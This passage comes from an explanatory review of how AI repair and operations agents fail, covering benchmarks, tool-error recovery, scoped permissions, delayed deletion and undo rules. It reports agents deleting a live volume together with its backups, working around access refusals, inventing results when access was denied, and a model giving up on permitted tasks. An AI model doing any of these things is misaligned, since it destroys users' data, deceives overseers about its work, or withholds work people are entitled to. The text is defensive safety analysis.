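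No agent attempted any of the three forbidden operations, which included deleting the whole application and reading stored passwords. However, none of these operations was among the 19 tools that the agents received, so an agent would have had to try a command it hadn't been offered. The PocketOS agent had a token that allowed the deletion, and the benchmark can't show how often an agent with that kind of access would use it.

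Most of the agents' failures were less dramatic. For most methods, more than half of the actions targeted a service that had a fault, but the remedy was usually wrong. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 carried out 46 actions in three runs, 44 of them aimed at faults that it never repaired. In one case, a service had received a faulty release and needed the previous one restored. Claude Code found the right service but restored the old release only after trying two useless changes to its settings and a third that the safety rules blocked. Two minutes later, the program removed the fault before the repair had taken effect.

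It is hard to tell whether the agents left customers better or worse off than if they had done nothing. Tian and colleagues compared the number of failed or slow requests with a run without any repairs. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine AI methods had more of them, in one case 50 per cent more. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by less than 1 per cent. These differences are hard to trust because there was only one run without repairs for each comparison, and chance variation between runs is evidently large. A method called Orbit took no repair actions and still had 7 per cent fewer failed or slow requests than the run without repairs, while another, OpsMem, took only five actions in three runs and had 24 per cent more.

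### Broken tools and giving up too soon

An agent can also run into errors from its own tools. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, classify errors by how the agent should respond. If a service is briefly unavailable, the agent should repeat the request, unless a duplicate could do harm. If the error message identifies a mistake in the request, the agent should correct it. If the service refuses access, the agent should stop and tell the user. Drastic repairs often begin when the agent instead tries to get around the refusal.

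*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with controlled failures in one or more tools. Some failures were temporary and others permanent. Some produced an error message, while others returned a plausible but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. Recovery meant retrying successfully, finding another route, or stopping when there was none. The table shows average recovery rates when the instructions warned the models that tools might fail.

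| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reports an error | 81% | 38% |
| The tool returns a wrong answer | 28% | 18% |

The models coped well only with the easiest kind of failure, where trying again is enough. For an agent with wide permissions, a wrong answer from a tool is more dangerous than an error message because the agent may act on it. If a tool wrongly reports that a volume is empty, deleting it looks harmless.

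On tasks with temporary, reported faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49 per cent without the warning and 75.5 per cent with it. Larger models were also better at recovery, but recovery improved slowly with size. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 18 percentage points to success on undisturbed tasks and only five to the recovery rate.

Many agents make the opposite mistake and give up when a second attempt would work. In the tests by Woo and colleagues, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried a request after a temporary error in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one never did. Li and colleagues call this "strategic defeatism" and found it most pronounced in a GPT-5 model, which often explained politely why it could not continue. It completed only 19 per cent of their 47 tasks, while the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55 per cent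 and human volunteers 94 per cent. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. Giving up is far from universal, since the agents in ReInBench corrected about half of their errors unaided.

The GPT-5 model made the fewest unwanted changes of all the models because giving up meant it made few changes of any kind. When it did act, it was no more careful. For every 100 required changes it made correctly, it made about six unwanted ones, compared with about five for Gemini 3 Flash.

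Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making agents either more persistent or more cautious in general. Woo and colleagues tried to encourage recovery by removing the failed request from the conversation and adding a note describing the error and what to do about it. Most models then handled temporary errors better, but Llama 3.3 70B stopped after only 2 per cent of errors that it could not fix, compared with 95 per cent without the change. When the researchers left the failed request in place and put the note in a new message, it stopped every time.

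They also tried this version on a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service and write the result to a file. When the service refused access, the agent invented a result in 5 of 12 runs without the note. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never invented a result. The sample is small and the models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) are weak by current standards, but the invented file resembles the improvised deletion because in both cases the agent had an instruction to finish and no clear instruction to stop.

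### Permissions that fit the task

Instructions and warnings change how often an agent makes a bad choice. Permissions limit what the choice can do, and they work even if the agent ignores every instruction. For the agent that tests the shop's new checkout page, the owner can narrow them in four steps:

- Place: the key works only in the test copy, so a command that names the live database fails.
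- Action: the key can read, write and restart, but not delete databases or change permissions.
- Time: the key expires after a few hours, so a forgotten copy in a settings file is useless to the next agent.
- Amount: the agent can change at most three things before someone looks at the result.

The owner must also remove other keys from the files that the agent can read, because a narrow key doesn't limit an agent that can also use a broad one.

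SRE-Marathon's software includes controls of this kind. It checks the target of every change, limits how many changes the agent can make per run, and allows most changes only after the agent has reported the incident they are meant to fix. The controls kept the agents inside the test system but did not stop ReAct from changing the wrong services within it. A repair agent needs access to everything it might have to repair, which limits how narrow its permissions can be. An agent that manages the live database may have a legitimate reason to delete something, so other safeguards have to deal with deletions that its permissions allow.

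### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, a delete command hides the data immediately but erases it only after a set period. Anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion during that period. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's orders at 6 p.m. and the last backup is from midnight. Restoring the backup would lose 18 hours of orders. If an engineer instead cancels the deletion at 6:10, the shop keeps all its past orders but loses ten minutes of service.

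The delay has to be longer than the time people need to notice the loss. People notice within minutes when a live database disappears, so 48 hours is plenty. That may be too short for an archive that the shop opens once a month. If an agent deletes the archive on a Friday at 6 p.m., a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. The host can reduce this risk by sending a list of what it is about to erase, preferably to someone other than the agent.

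Delayed deletion can also confuse an agent. If the agent deletes old files because a disk is full, the disk stays full for two days. The agent may conclude that it hasn't deleted enough and go on to delete files that matter. The reply to its command should therefore state when the space will become free. An agent with permission to skip the delay may do that next, so only a person should have this permission. Skipping the delay is sometimes legitimate, for instance when a customer has a right to have personal data erased.

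Backups protect against a deletion only if the command that deletes the original cannot also delete them. At PocketOS, a single deletion removed both the volume and its backups, just as a single fault disabled both of Ariane 5's navigation units. A copy on a different disk would have survived a disk failure, but not a token with permission to delete both disks. The copy needs to be in a separate account, where the agent's credentials let it add new backups at most, but not change or delete existing ones. Someone also has to restore a backup from time to time to check that it works.

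### Undo if things get worse

Delayed deletion makes one action reversible. Chen, Pan and colleagues extended the idea to a whole repair in STRATUS (2025), the system that appears in SREGym as Stratus. They call their rule transactional no-regression: a group of changes must either leave the system no worse than before or disappear again. In outline, it works like this:

1. Measure how bad the situation is, for example by the share of failing requests.
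2. Make a small number of changes, using only commands that have a known way to reverse them.
3. Measure again.
4. If the situation is worse, reverse the changes in the opposite order. Otherwise keep them.
5. If the fault is still there, try a different plan.

Let s₀ be the severity at the start and sₙ the severity after n groups of changes. Each group either ends with sₙ ≤ sₙ₋₁ or returns the system to its earlier state, where the severity is sₙ₋₁. The final severity therefore cannot exceed s₀, however many harmful changes the agent tries.

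For example, 30 per cent of the shop's checkouts are failing. The agent moves all the customers from server A to server B, and the failure rate rises to 45 per cent. It moves them back, so the change harms customers only briefly, and the rate returns to 30 per cent. Then it restores the previous release. The rate falls to 2 per cent, so the agent keeps that change.

The guarantee holds only if the undo restores the earlier state, nobody else changes the same parts in the meantime, and the measurement captures the harm. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If an agent deletes the only backup, no checkouts fail, so the measured severity stays the same and the rule does not trigger an undo. Step 2 has to prevent the deletion by excluding commands that the system cannot reverse.

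The timing of the second measurement also matters, because many good repairs make things worse at first. A restart takes a server out of service for a minute, and engineers often end a metastable overload by rejecting most requests for a while. If the system measures too early, it will undo a repair that would have worked.

Chen and colleagues report that, in their own tests, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier agents on two benchmarks. On one of them, ITBench, an agent can succeed without removing the defect. On SREGym, a harder test, STRATUS had the highest repair rate, which Clark and colleagues credit to its undo-and-retry method. Consistent with that explanation, STRATUS made an average of 3.8 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

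But the advantage was small. With the same model, Stratus repaired 78.5 per cent of the faults, and Claude Code, without this method, repaired 75.6 per cent. With unrelated disturbances, Claude Code was well ahead, at 76.3 per cent against 61.1 for Stratus. The agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undo. Several people also worked on both Stratus and SREGym. The rule is mainly meant to limit the damage from failed attempts, which repair rates don't measure and SREGym does not report separately. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, recommends safety rules that allow agents' actions to be rolled back, but notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

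### What nobody can undo

An undo command can restore a setting, but not what happened while the setting was wrong. Some actions leave more behind than others:

| Action | What people can reverse | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a setting | The setting | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Restarting a server | Nothing needs reversing | Loss of unsaved data and of clues to the fault |
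| Deleting data with a delay | The deletion, until the delay ends | The interruption |
| Erasing the only copy | Nothing | The whole loss |
| Paying a supplier | The payment, if the supplier agrees | Fees and delay |
| Emailing customers | Nothing, though a correction can follow | They have read it |
| Publishing a password | The password, by replacing it | Data that someone copied before then |
| Moving a vehicle or machine | Its position | Any injury or damage |

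Whether an action is reversible also depends on the circumstances. Deleting a database can be undone only if a current copy exists elsewhere. An agent, or the software that checks its commands, therefore needs to look for that copy before deleting anything and can't rely on a fixed list of dangerous commands.

For the actions that remain irreversible, the usual safeguard is to require a person's approval. If that person has to approve dozens of harmless commands a day, automation complacency sets in and they approve the dangerous one as quickly as the rest. Approval works better if the system asks only about irreversible actions and describes the consequences in the request. The shop's owner would learn almost nothing from "Delete volume 7?" and would probably answer differently if asked "Delete the live order database, with 41,000 orders and no other copy?"
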